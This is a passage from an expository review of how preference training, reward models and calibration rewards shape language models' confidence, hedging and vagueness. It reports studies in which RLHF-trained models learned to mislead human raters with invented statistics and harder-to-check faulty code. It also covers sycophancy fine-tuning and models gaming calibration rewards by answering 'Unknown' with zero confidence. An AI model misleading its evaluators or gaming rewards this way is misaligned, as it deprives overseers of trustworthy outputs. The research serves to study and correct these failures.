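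The researchers had a language model rewrite each answer to make it vaguer, then rewrite the vague version to make it specific again. They compared these two rewrites so that each pair would differ in vagueness and as little else as possible, since any quirks added by rewriting should appear in both. They used 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, where a good answer needs detail. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

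The paper reports two measures. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer prefers the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer and the human majority disagree:

skew = (pairs where the scorer prefers the vague answer) ÷ (all pairs)

miscalibration = (pairs where scorer and people choose differently) ÷ (all pairs)

This second measure is unrelated to whether confidence matches accuracy, the usual sense of calibration. Suppose people choose the vague answer in 25 of 100 pairs and a reward model chooses it in 80. They must disagree on at least 55 pairs, even if the reward model chooses the vague answer in all 25 pairs where people did. The 80% skew would be harmless if people also preferred the vague answer in the same 80 pairs.

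Four reward models, all trained on a Skywork preference collection, disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs where one answer was vaguer, on average. Random choices would differ from people's on about half. The reward models chose the vague answer much more often than people did. Disagreement averaged 39.4% across the five features the study examined, and was about 15% for answers formatted as lists, which people also liked. Three AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favored vague answers more than people did.

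These human votes match the Community Alignment data, where raters favored concrete suggestions by a wide margin. Under the rater model, people could also reward vagueness, but on these questions only the scorers did. If training on such scores makes a language model vague, the scorer could be a bigger cause than the raters.

A vague rewrite inevitably loses some content, so the test can't separate a preference for unspecific wording from a preference for covering more aspects. The questions are also narrow. People might like vague answers more when the questions are about personal problems, as people on Reddit did with anecdotes and encouragement.

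### Repairing the reward models with new pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues suspected that reward models rely too much on features that happen to correlate with a response being chosen. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12 on average) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36).

The repair uses counterfactual data augmentation, which adds training pairs that differ only in the unwanted feature. The researchers took existing preference data, created versions of answers with more of a feature such as vagueness, and labelled those versions as worse. They then trained the reward model further on these pairs, so preferring vague answers no longer helps it predict the label.

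After the repair, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the scorers' and people's skew rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. These averages cover all five features and don't show how much of the gain came from vagueness. Matching people's overall rate of choosing vague answers is also easier than choosing the same answers they do, and the repaired reward model still disagreed with the human majority on almost a third of the pairs.

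A similar fix could work for weakeners, but the labels would have to depend on whether the answer is correct. If developers labelled every hedged version as the better answer, the reward model would learn to reward hedging even on near-certain answers.

### How one scorer can punish doubt and reward vagueness

The results on weakeners and vagueness are compatible if the two are treated as separate qualities. A weakener is a short, recognizable phrase that a scorer can penalize without judging the claim that follows. A vague answer has no such phrase, and it can look complete because it mentions several aspects of the subject.

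A made-up scoring rule shows how the two combine. Suppose a scorer adds 0.3 points for each aspect an answer mentions and takes off 1 point for a weakener. Four answers about exercise would then score as follows:

| Answer | Aspects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, no weakener | 4 | 1.2 |
| Specific, no weakener | 1 | 0.3 |
| Broad, with weakener | 4 | 0.2 |
| Specific, with weakener | 1 | −0.7 |

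The Bradley–Terry formula gives the broad plain answer a 71% chance of beating the specific plain one and an 87% chance of beating the specific hedged one. Training on this score would remove weakeners and make answers less specific. A user might then complain that the model never commits to anything, while a researcher who counts weakeners would find almost none and call the model overconfident.

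Of the real scorers, GPT-4o comes closest to showing both biases. In EMBER, it rejected many correct answers that contained weakeners, and in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, it was one of the three AI judges whose average result favored vague answers. But the two studies used different tasks, and the average may hide differences between the judges. To confirm that one scorer has both biases, researchers would need to have it score four versions of each answer, like those in the table.

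### Rubrics that tell the judge to score uncertainty

Developers can also explicitly ask an AI judge to consider whether an answer's confidence is justified. This is common in scoring modeled on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which an AI judge scores answers against written scales. The five-point scale described earlier, from *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, rates "I don't know" above an unhedged answer that is probably wrong.

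Whether the scale also rewards a weakener depends on the score for a right but hedged answer. Suppose it is 4, one point below the same answer without the hedge. A hedged answer that is entirely wrong scores 2, so with probability p of being right, the expected score with a weakener is 4p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 2p. The expected score is 1 + 4p for the plain answer and 3 for "I don't know". All three are equal at p = 50%. Above that, the plain answer scores highest, and below it, "I don't know" does. Under this scale, a language model would learn either to answer plainly or to say "I don't know", and the scale would do little to encourage an answer like "probably 1912".

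The calculation also assumes that the judge identifies right answers without error and that a hedge doesn't affect its verdict. If the judge instead accepts and rejects answers at GPT-4o's rates in EMBER, shown in the table above, a plain answer scores higher on average on this scale than "I don't know" once it has a 43% chance of being right, rather than 50%. It scores higher than a hedged answer from about 29%. GPT-4o had a reference answer, and a judge without one would probably accept more wrong answers, which would make guessing more attractive.

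The test by Leng and colleagues offers limited evidence about reward models trained on such data. UltraRM-13B, from the UltraFeedback project, had the weakest preference for high confidence scores of the 15 reward models. It favored the high score on 55% of rejected answers with the confidence prompt and 48% without the prompt. Its training may have made it less biased. But it also picked the chosen answer in only 68% of the original pairs, compared with 92% for ArmoRM, so it may just be less sensitive to the text in general.

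A scale that compares confidence with correctness also doesn't penalize vagueness. "Exercise supports health" is correct and confident, so it can earn full marks despite giving little information. A developer who wants specific answers would need a separate item for specificity, and the judge would have to apply it despite its own bias toward broad answers.

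## Models compared before and after preference training

A scorer's bias reaches users only if the language model learns it, and the most direct way to check is to compare the same model before and after preference training. In these comparisons, preference training had mixed effects on token probabilities. It slightly raised stated confidence that was already near the top of the scale, and it shifted wording from phrases that weaken a claim towards phrases that strengthen it. Several comparisons also include other kinds of training, so raters' choices may explain only part of the change.

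### Token probabilities

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made this effect well known. OpenAI plotted the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions against how often those answers were right. The two matched closely after the initial training on text and less well after later training, which included RLHF. Leng and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, possibly by concentrating their probabilities on fewer answers.

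Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made a similar comparison with six newer open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects. Each instruction-tuned model took the test twice, once with a plain prompt like the one for its base version and once with the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's messages from the model's. These are simple averages over the six models:

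| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| Instruction-tuned, chat template | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Most of the increase in ECE therefore came from the tuning, and the chat template added a little. The increase varied widely between models. With the template, ECE rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for the larger Llama model and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smaller Gemma model.

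ECE alone doesn't show the direction of the error, but the Gemma result is hard to explain without overconfidence. The tuned model got 41.9% of the questions wrong, almost the same as its ECE, which is what we would expect if it gave nearly 100% to whichever option it chose. (The paper says it scored all four options, but the model's average squared error is too high for that method and fits a score for the chosen option alone.)

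Like other comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models, this one can't isolate preference training. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, come closer. They took one model, Qwen3 4B, trained it on supervised examples, and then trained that version further with DPO. They tested both versions on five datasets, first after training on the same dataset and then after training only on MMLU:

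| Test | ECE before and after DPO, same dataset | ECE before and after DPO, trained on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 21.7 → 19.4 | 39.8 → 40.6 |
| SNLI | 25.2 → 26.7 | 18.5 → 17.7 |
| ANLI | 24.7 → 24.7 | 17.4 → 23.3 |
| TLDR | 28.1 → 28.5 | 33.5 → 35.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.8 → 25.9 | 19.9 → 23.1 |

When training and test questions came from the same dataset, DPO left the average ECE almost unchanged at about 25 points. On unfamiliar datasets it raised the average by about 2 points, mostly because of ANLI and CommonsenseQA. The supervised version was already badly calibrated, so DPO contributed little of the total error. Parikh and colleagues built their training data from reasoning generated by another model, DeepSeek-R1, so their result is better evidence about DPO as a method than about whether raters prefer confident answers.

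They attribute the increases to the DPO objective, which compares two answers but doesn't fix the probability of either. Suppose a model initially gives each of two answers a probability of 30%. Training can double the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by raising the chosen answer to 60%, or by leaving it at 30% and cutting the rejected answer to 15%. DPO scores both changes equally, although the model's confidence in the chosen answer is twice as high in the first case.

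CATTO adds a term to the training objective that penalizes mismatches between each token's probability and an estimate of whether the token is correct. With this term, expected calibration error (ECE) was lower than after DPO alone on every test, and also lower than before DPO. Preference training therefore doesn't have to make token probabilities less calibrated.

Even where ECE barely changed, the probabilities may have become less useful for choosing between answers. Parikh and colleagues had each version generate eight answers to a question and kept the one with the highest confidence. On four of the five datasets, this method was 1.5 to 4 points less accurate after DPO, although DPO had improved accuracy on single answers. The drop may instead have occurred because the eight answers became more alike, leaving less to choose from.

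### Why sharper probabilities need not sound surer

Training can concentrate probability on the likeliest tokens even if the reward doesn't depend on tone. Suppose that on one type of question a model gives option A 80% and option B 20%, and that A is right 80% of the time and B the other 20%. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions, the average reward is 0.8 for answering A and 0.2 for answering B.

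Training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.6/β), according to the formula for the penalized optimum. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 403, so the odds rise from 4 to about 1,600 and the probability of A rises from 80% to 99.9%. A is still right only 80% of the time, so a calibration plot would show the model as about 20 points overconfident.

But a user may prefer a model that gives the likelier answer every time, and the old model would have picked the less likely one a fifth of the time. The new model can still express doubt by answering "Probably A, but it could be B." The letter A in that sentence might have a probability of 99.9%, because the number now reflects how consistently the model picks A.

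Conversely, a model could stop writing "probably" while the probabilities of its answer options stay the same, and a plot of those probabilities would show no change.

### Confidence scores that models state

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked models to state their confidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the paper found that stated scores were better calibrated than token probabilities in models given further training after the initial stage. That fits the example above, since a model that always picks A may still be able to output an 80% chance that A is right. But Tian and colleagues compared two measures of the same model, and stated confidence can be the better calibrated of the two even if its calibration got worse during training.

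Leng and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm), and Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO (direct preference optimization). Each version answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. In both pairs, the supervised version, from before preference training, used a wider range of scores, while the preference-trained version mostly gave high ones.

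The researchers then trained their own models with PPO and tested them on six datasets. The ECE of Llama 3 8B fell in 9 of 12 comparisons between the supervised and PPO versions, although the researchers describe the result as worse calibration. ECE can fall while confidence rises if accuracy rises faster. When Llama 3 8B reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, its accuracy rose from 54.8% before PPO to 73.9% after, and its ECE fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after.

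The same sum gives a rough estimate of average confidence on all six datasets. These figures are for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly, without reasoning first:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 51.5% | 42.6 points | 94.1% | 0.55 |
| PPO, ordinary prompts | 54.1% | 41.1 points | 95.2% | 0.55 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for a score | 53.8% | 45.9 points | 99.7% | 0.51 |

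Ordinary PPO raised the implied confidence by about one point. The paper also tested Mistral 7B, and tested both models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The implied confidence rose in all 24 comparisons, by at most 2.3 points. The increases were small partly because the supervised models' implied confidence was already near the top of the scale.

The last row shows a larger change. In this case, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, and training used the ordinary reward model, which tends to favor high scores. Implied confidence rose to nearly 100%, and the scores became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The reward could act on the scores directly, whereas ordinary PPO never asked for a score, so any effect on stated confidence had to carry over from other answers.

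Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found higher calibration error in stated confidence after instruction tuning. When they asked for a percentage, average ECE was 39.3 points for base models and 60.8 for tuned models with the chat template. These errors are much larger than those for token probabilities, but they come from a different task. The models had to rate every option, not just the one they would choose, so three-quarters of the answers they rated were wrong. A model that gave every option 86% would have an ECE of 61 points. The figures therefore don't contradict Tian and colleagues, and they probably exaggerate how overconfident a model is about the answers it gives.

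Part of the effect depends on whether the answer is presented as the model's own. On average, the tuned models gave the same answer 18.1 percentage points more confidence when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 11.2 points. This bias can distort a comparison between versions, because a base model rates an answer in ordinary text while a chat model rates what looks like its own earlier reply. But it doesn't explain the whole difference, since the tuned models' average ECE was still 54.8 points without the chat template, compared with 39.3 for the base models. The bias was measured only in tuned models, so it could come from preference training or from any other part of the tuning.

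### The words that models choose

A change in stated scores may not carry over to ordinary sentences. Zhou and colleagues compared the wording of three versions of GPT-3, which they describe as a base model, a supervised model and an RLHF model. The first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base models and the versions given both supervised training and RLHF.

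This is the closest evidence that preference training makes a model's wording more confident, and it is consistent with reward models penalizing weakeners. But only the GPT-3 comparison separates RLHF from supervised training, and a new release may also differ in its data or other training. The paper's text gives the direction of the reversal but not its size. The pattern isn't universal, since Llama 2 7B used more weakeners than strengtheners in the paper's wider test of publicly available models. OpenAI reported that its RLHF training had made InstructGPT hedge too much.

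The prompts also limit what the result shows. Zhou and colleagues used 49 prompts with multiple-choice questions, and in 40 of them they asked the model to express certainty or doubt, in one case to "incorporate a hedge or a strengthener". The test therefore mainly shows which marker a model produces when told to use one. A base model also has no training in following instructions, so it may treat such a prompt as text to continue.

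On the one prompt that asked only for an answer, the publicly available models used a marker of any kind in 5% of replies. Most users would have seen a plain statement, which people in the trivia game relied on about as much as a strengthener. If RLHF replaces weakeners with plain statements, counting strengtheners will miss most of the change. To measure it, researchers would have to ask a model the same open questions before and after preference training, without mentioning confidence, and count how often each version expresses doubt.

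### Rewarding agreement and certainty directly

In the studies above, training could favor confidence only through preferences about whole answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) rewarded confident wording directly. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, and Qwen3-8B earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting the user and earned 0.2 for doing neither. It could also earn up to 0.5 points for using words such as "certainly" and "definitely".

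Expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 MMLU questions rose from 9.7 points before training to 10.3 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38) and not the collapse described in the paper's title. A control model trained on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 9.9. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a difference this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, a stronger training signal, or both.

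The reward for confident words was also weak. It depended on the share of 11 listed terms that appeared in the answer, so a single "certainly" added only about 0.09 points. A model that did not agree with a user's wrong answer could score higher by staying noncommittal than by correcting the user, so the reward partly favored hedging. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the user in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo attributes these corrections to instruction tuning, but elsewhere the paper says the starting model had no fine-tuning.

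The study also measured only the probabilities of the letters A to D, so it would not have detected a change in tone, such as the model saying "certainly" far more often. It is therefore weak evidence that rewarding agreement damages token probabilities, and it provides no evidence about how rewarding agreement affects the text users read.

### Answers that convince people when they are wrong

A model can also become more convincing without using more confident words. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still judge a model's answers after PPO training. In the reading task, a Llama 2 7B model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek-Coder 7B model wrote Python programs.

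The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on users' choices on Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of answers and arguments in this kind of task. For programming, they used no preference data and rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters in a pilot study, who had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. The readers had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Training barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the answers:

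| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in accuracy can't explain the difference. With the task-specific reward, readers misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, up from 42.9%. They were choosing between two options, so random guessing would have been more accurate. The readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so neither group was putting in less effort.

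Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but after training the evidence was more persuasive and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. In one example about academic publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and a reader cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Both versions opened with "I think Answer B is right", so counting epistemic markers would not have revealed a difference. In programming, the trained model's faulty code was harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote.

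Wen and colleagues measured what people believed, so these results don't show that the models expressed more confidence. They suggest that the chance of noticing an error, d in the rater model, can fall during training. With the task-specific reward, readers caught 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a weakener lowers the rating by 0.1 points but reduces the penalty for a noticed error by 1 point. Hedging then raises the expected rating when the chance of being right is below 83% at the first detection rate, and below 71% at the second. A developer who collects new ratings from the trained model could therefore find that raters reward hedging less than before, even though their taste for it hasn't changed.

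Better feedback may prevent this. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

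## What happens when the reward for confidence is changed

Comparing a model before and after preference training rarely isolates the effect of the reward. A cleaner test keeps the model and prompts the same and changes only how confidence is rewarded. If the reward determines how confident the model sounds, its confidence should change with the reward. Most studies of this kind use stated confidence scores. These scores generally moved in the intended direction, but some rewards also taught a model to stop trying to answer.

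### Two corrections to RLHF

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favor high confidence scores even on bad answers, tried two corrections. Neither needs an answer key.

PPO-M corrects the reward model before reinforcement learning begins:

1. Take pairs in which the chosen answer is clearly better than the rejected one, and add a system prompt that asks for a confidence score.
2. Make two copies of every answer, one ending in a random high score and one in a random low score.
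3. Train the existing reward model further, so that a chosen answer earns more with the high score and a rejected answer earns more with the low one.
4. Run PPO with the corrected reward model.

The third step minimizes

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

As in the earlier repair for vagueness, the new pairs differ in only one feature. After the correction, the share of rejected answers on which the reward model for Llama 3 8B preferred the high score fell from 94% to 38%. The share also fell on chosen answers, from 97% to 64%, which is a side effect, since the high score was supposed to be preferred there. When no scores were attached, the reward model preferred the chosen answer about as often as before (82%, down from 83%).

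PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the arithmetic during PPO. It removes the confidence score from the answer, gets a reward r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards, r_avg. Each batch of answers contributes 10% to the new average and the old average contributes 90%. The final reward is

r + 2 × (r − r_avg) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer with r = 2 ends up with 2.8 if the model stated 0.9 and 1.2 if it stated 0.1. An answer with r = 0 ends up with −0.8 and 0.8. High confidence therefore pays only on answers that the reward model likes more than usual.

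The table shows simple averages over six question sets for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly, along with its scores on two tests of general chat ability:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 41.1 points | 0.55 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for a score | 53.8% | 45.9 points | 0.51 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 37.5 points | 0.56 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
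| PPO-C | 53.6% | 33.4 points | 0.54 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

The fairest comparison is between PPO-M and the version above it, because both trained on the same prompts and only the reward model differed. Correcting the reward model cut ECE by 8.4 points without reducing accuracy or chat ability. Average confidence fell from nearly 100% to at most 92% with PPO-M and at most 87% with PPO-C. These upper limits are the sum of accuracy and ECE, which average confidence can't exceed.

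The models gave lower confidence scores, but the AUROC stayed close to 0.5, meaning the scores were still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. This may be partly because both methods tie confidence to the reward model's ratings, which are only loosely related to whether an answer is correct.

A version for DPO did better on this point. Leng and colleagues took a Mistral 7B model that had already gone through DPO and trained it further on the pairs with confidence scores. Average ECE fell from 39.5 to 26.4 points, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.61. But ordinary DPO on the same pairs without the scores cut ECE to 32.5, so about half of the drop in ECE came from the extra data.

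### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

When an answer key is available, the reward can depend on whether the stated confidence was justified. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score when the stated probability equals the true one. A common example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to (q − outcome)², where q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

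Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a type of question. If it states a confidence of 0.9, its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it states 0.6, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Stating 0.3 also gives a penalty of 0.33, so the rule penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. In general, for stated confidence q and accuracy p, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q = p.

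Other reasonable-looking penalties fail this test. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.48 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.0, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. PPO-C has a similar weakness because its adjustment is linear in the stated score. A model whose expected reward is even slightly above the running average does best by stating full confidence.

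The Brier score has a loophole of its own. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states zero confidence has a penalty of exactly zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − outcome)²

A model that states its true chance p of being correct now has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be correct and state its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer has p = 0 and earns zero, which is never more than the expected reward for trying.

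### Training on calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues at MIT call this method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). They used it to train the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They trained a second copy on the same questions with the usual right-or-wrong reward.

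| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

RLCR made the confidence scores more informative on HotpotQA, where AUROC was 0.50 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.69 with RLCR. On mathematics, ECE was 26 points with the right-or-wrong reward and 10 with RLCR, and accuracy was almost the same.

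In the MIT EECS news article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, co-author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. In the table, that holds for the six tests other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, ECE fell because accuracy rose by 23 points. But accuracy and ECE after ordinary training add up to 100%, which suggests that the model stated complete confidence nearly every time.

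RLCR also changes the prompt by instructing the model to write an analysis of its own uncertainty. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues gave the ordinarily trained model the same prompt, and its ECE fell only from 37 to 34 points. RLCR without the written analysis reached 9 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The analysis also lengthened answers from an average of 113 tokens to 249.

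Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic reward instead: log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, with limits to keep it finite. On its own, this reward has the same loophole as the Brier score. They avoided it by having the model answer first, freezing the answer, and training only the confidence score that followed.

At first, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B mostly stated a confidence of 8 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. After training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it used a much wider range of scores. ECE fell from 34.6 to 2.3 points and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The improvement carried over unevenly to new subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 44.8 to 11.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC improved but ECE stayed at about 29 points.

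Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested PPO-M and PPO-C on TriviaQA and measured ECEs of 32.6 and 36.1 points, close to the untrained model's 34.6. Accuracy was lower with both methods, so those models probably differed in more than their confidence. Still, the gap suggests that a reward based on correct answers can improve calibration far more than one based on a reward model's score.

### Rewards that lean towards doubt or certainty

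Under a proper scoring rule, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that it is right, but the rule can still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ordered eight rewards by this asymmetry in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Two columns in the table below show how much expected reward a model loses if it is right 60% of the time but states 80% or 40%. These values follow from the paper's formulas. The other columns show average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, after Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on each of three datasets. A positive number means overconfidence.

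| Reward | Cost of stating 80% | Cost of stating 40% | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 | +56.8 | +33.5 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | +18.3 | +8.2 | +33.1 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | +3.8 | +1.4 | +13.2 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.030 | 0.035 | +1.5 | −3.0 | +15.6 |
| Brier-1 (the RLCR reward) | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 | −0.8 | +12.3 |
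| Underconfidence-1 | 0.052 | 0.043 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 | −4.2 | −3.6 | +10.9 |
| Brier-log Hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +10.8 |

The trained models broadly followed the order. Most of the change came at the top, where the reward goes from ignoring confidence to rewarding calibration. Further down, the differences were small and sometimes reversed. The reward that most favoured doubt never made this model more than 3 points underconfident, and on HotpotQA every version remained overconfident.

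These rewards are closely related to the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a quiz draws its confidence threshold t at random, deducts t/(1 − t) for an error, and counts an answer only if the stated confidence is above t. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average score is exactly the Brier-log Hybrid. If lower thresholds are more likely, with probability proportional to 1 − t, the average score is Brier-1. Moving down the table therefore means facing strict thresholds more often.

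The average gap between confidence and accuracy can be near zero even when a model is underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others. After training with Brier-1 on BigMath, the model was underconfident on easy questions, getting 95.3% right with an average stated confidence of 86.1%. It was overconfident on hard ones, where it got 31.2% right but stated 50.5%. This resembles the earlier calculation in which a reward model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones treats both alike, although this model could tell them apart, but only partly.

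### When giving up pays

Tan and colleagues use "confidence reward hacking" for a model deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence to avoid a calibration penalty. Whether this increases the reward depends on how heavily calibration is weighted against correctness. Brier-2 keeps the one point for a right answer but doubles the Brier penalty. If a model has probability p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative when p is below 50%, whereas a wrong answer with zero confidence earns zero. Log-1 adds one point for a right answer to the logarithmic reward, and a deliberate wrong answer then has the higher expected reward when p is below about 65%.

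The researchers tested this on a version of HotpotQA in which easy questions come with both of the relevant paragraphs, medium ones with one, and hard ones with neither:

| Reward | Giving up pays if the chance of being right is | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier-1 | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
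| Brier-2 | below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-1 | below 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score alone | below 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In relative terms, accuracy fell most on the hardest questions, as we would expect if the model gave up where it was least likely to succeed. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, where ordinary training reached an accuracy of 42%, both Brier-2 and Log-1 reduced accuracy to almost zero. On BigMath they reduced it only slightly, even on hard questions that the model usually got wrong, so the thresholds don't fully predict when a model will give up.

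Calibration measures do not detect this failure. When the Brier score was the only reward, the model trained on BigMath had an expected calibration error of 0.5 points, but it answered about one question in 10,000 correctly.

A simpler reward with three values, for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, carries the same risk. With a 1-point penalty for errors, abstaining earns more than answering when the chance of being right is below 50%, the same threshold as Brier-2. A model that is right 42% of the time and can't tell which questions it will get right therefore earns the most by declining all of them. The earlier work on abstention penalties also describes this outcome. The model may then get stuck declining, because Tan and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and trained on the differences between their rewards. If all eight are "Unknown" with zero confidence, they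 earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing about how to answer.

Even a reward without the loophole can weaken the incentive to try. On DeepMath, accuracy was 26.4% with the Brier-log Hybrid and 42.4% with the correctness-only reward. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and reports that chance as its confidence, its expected reward for trying is 0.30 under the correctness-only reward, 0.09 under Brier-1 and about 0.05 under the hybrid. The smaller reward may make training favor accuracy less strongly, although the lower accuracy could also come from unstable training.

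### From stated scores to ordinary prose

These experiments trained models with at most 9 billion parameters to attach a confidence score to an answer, and most used questions with an answer key. None of the results above includes a count of weakeners. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the answer was already fixed, so the reward could not change its wording. As in DeVilling's trivia example, a model could give well-calibrated scores and still word every answer as a plain statement.

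LACIE, a 2024 method that Bani-Harouni and colleagues use for comparison, comes closer to ordinary wording. A second model acts as a listener and infers the speaker's confidence from the text. DPO then favors answers whose apparent confidence matches their correctness. LACIE reached an ECE of 12 points and an AUROC of 0.72 on TriviaQA. Tan and colleagues note that it also encouraged models to abstain when unsure. LACIE too depends on knowing which answers are right.

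Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that an AI judge or a reward model trained on human preferences could grade answers in place of an answer key. A proper scoring rule would then train the model to state the chance that the grader accepts an answer, which can be much higher than the chance that the answer is right. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may distort the confidence a model learns to state.

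The size of the distortion depends on how many errors the grader catches. If the grader accepts every right answer and catches a share d of wrong ones, the best confidence to state is

p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

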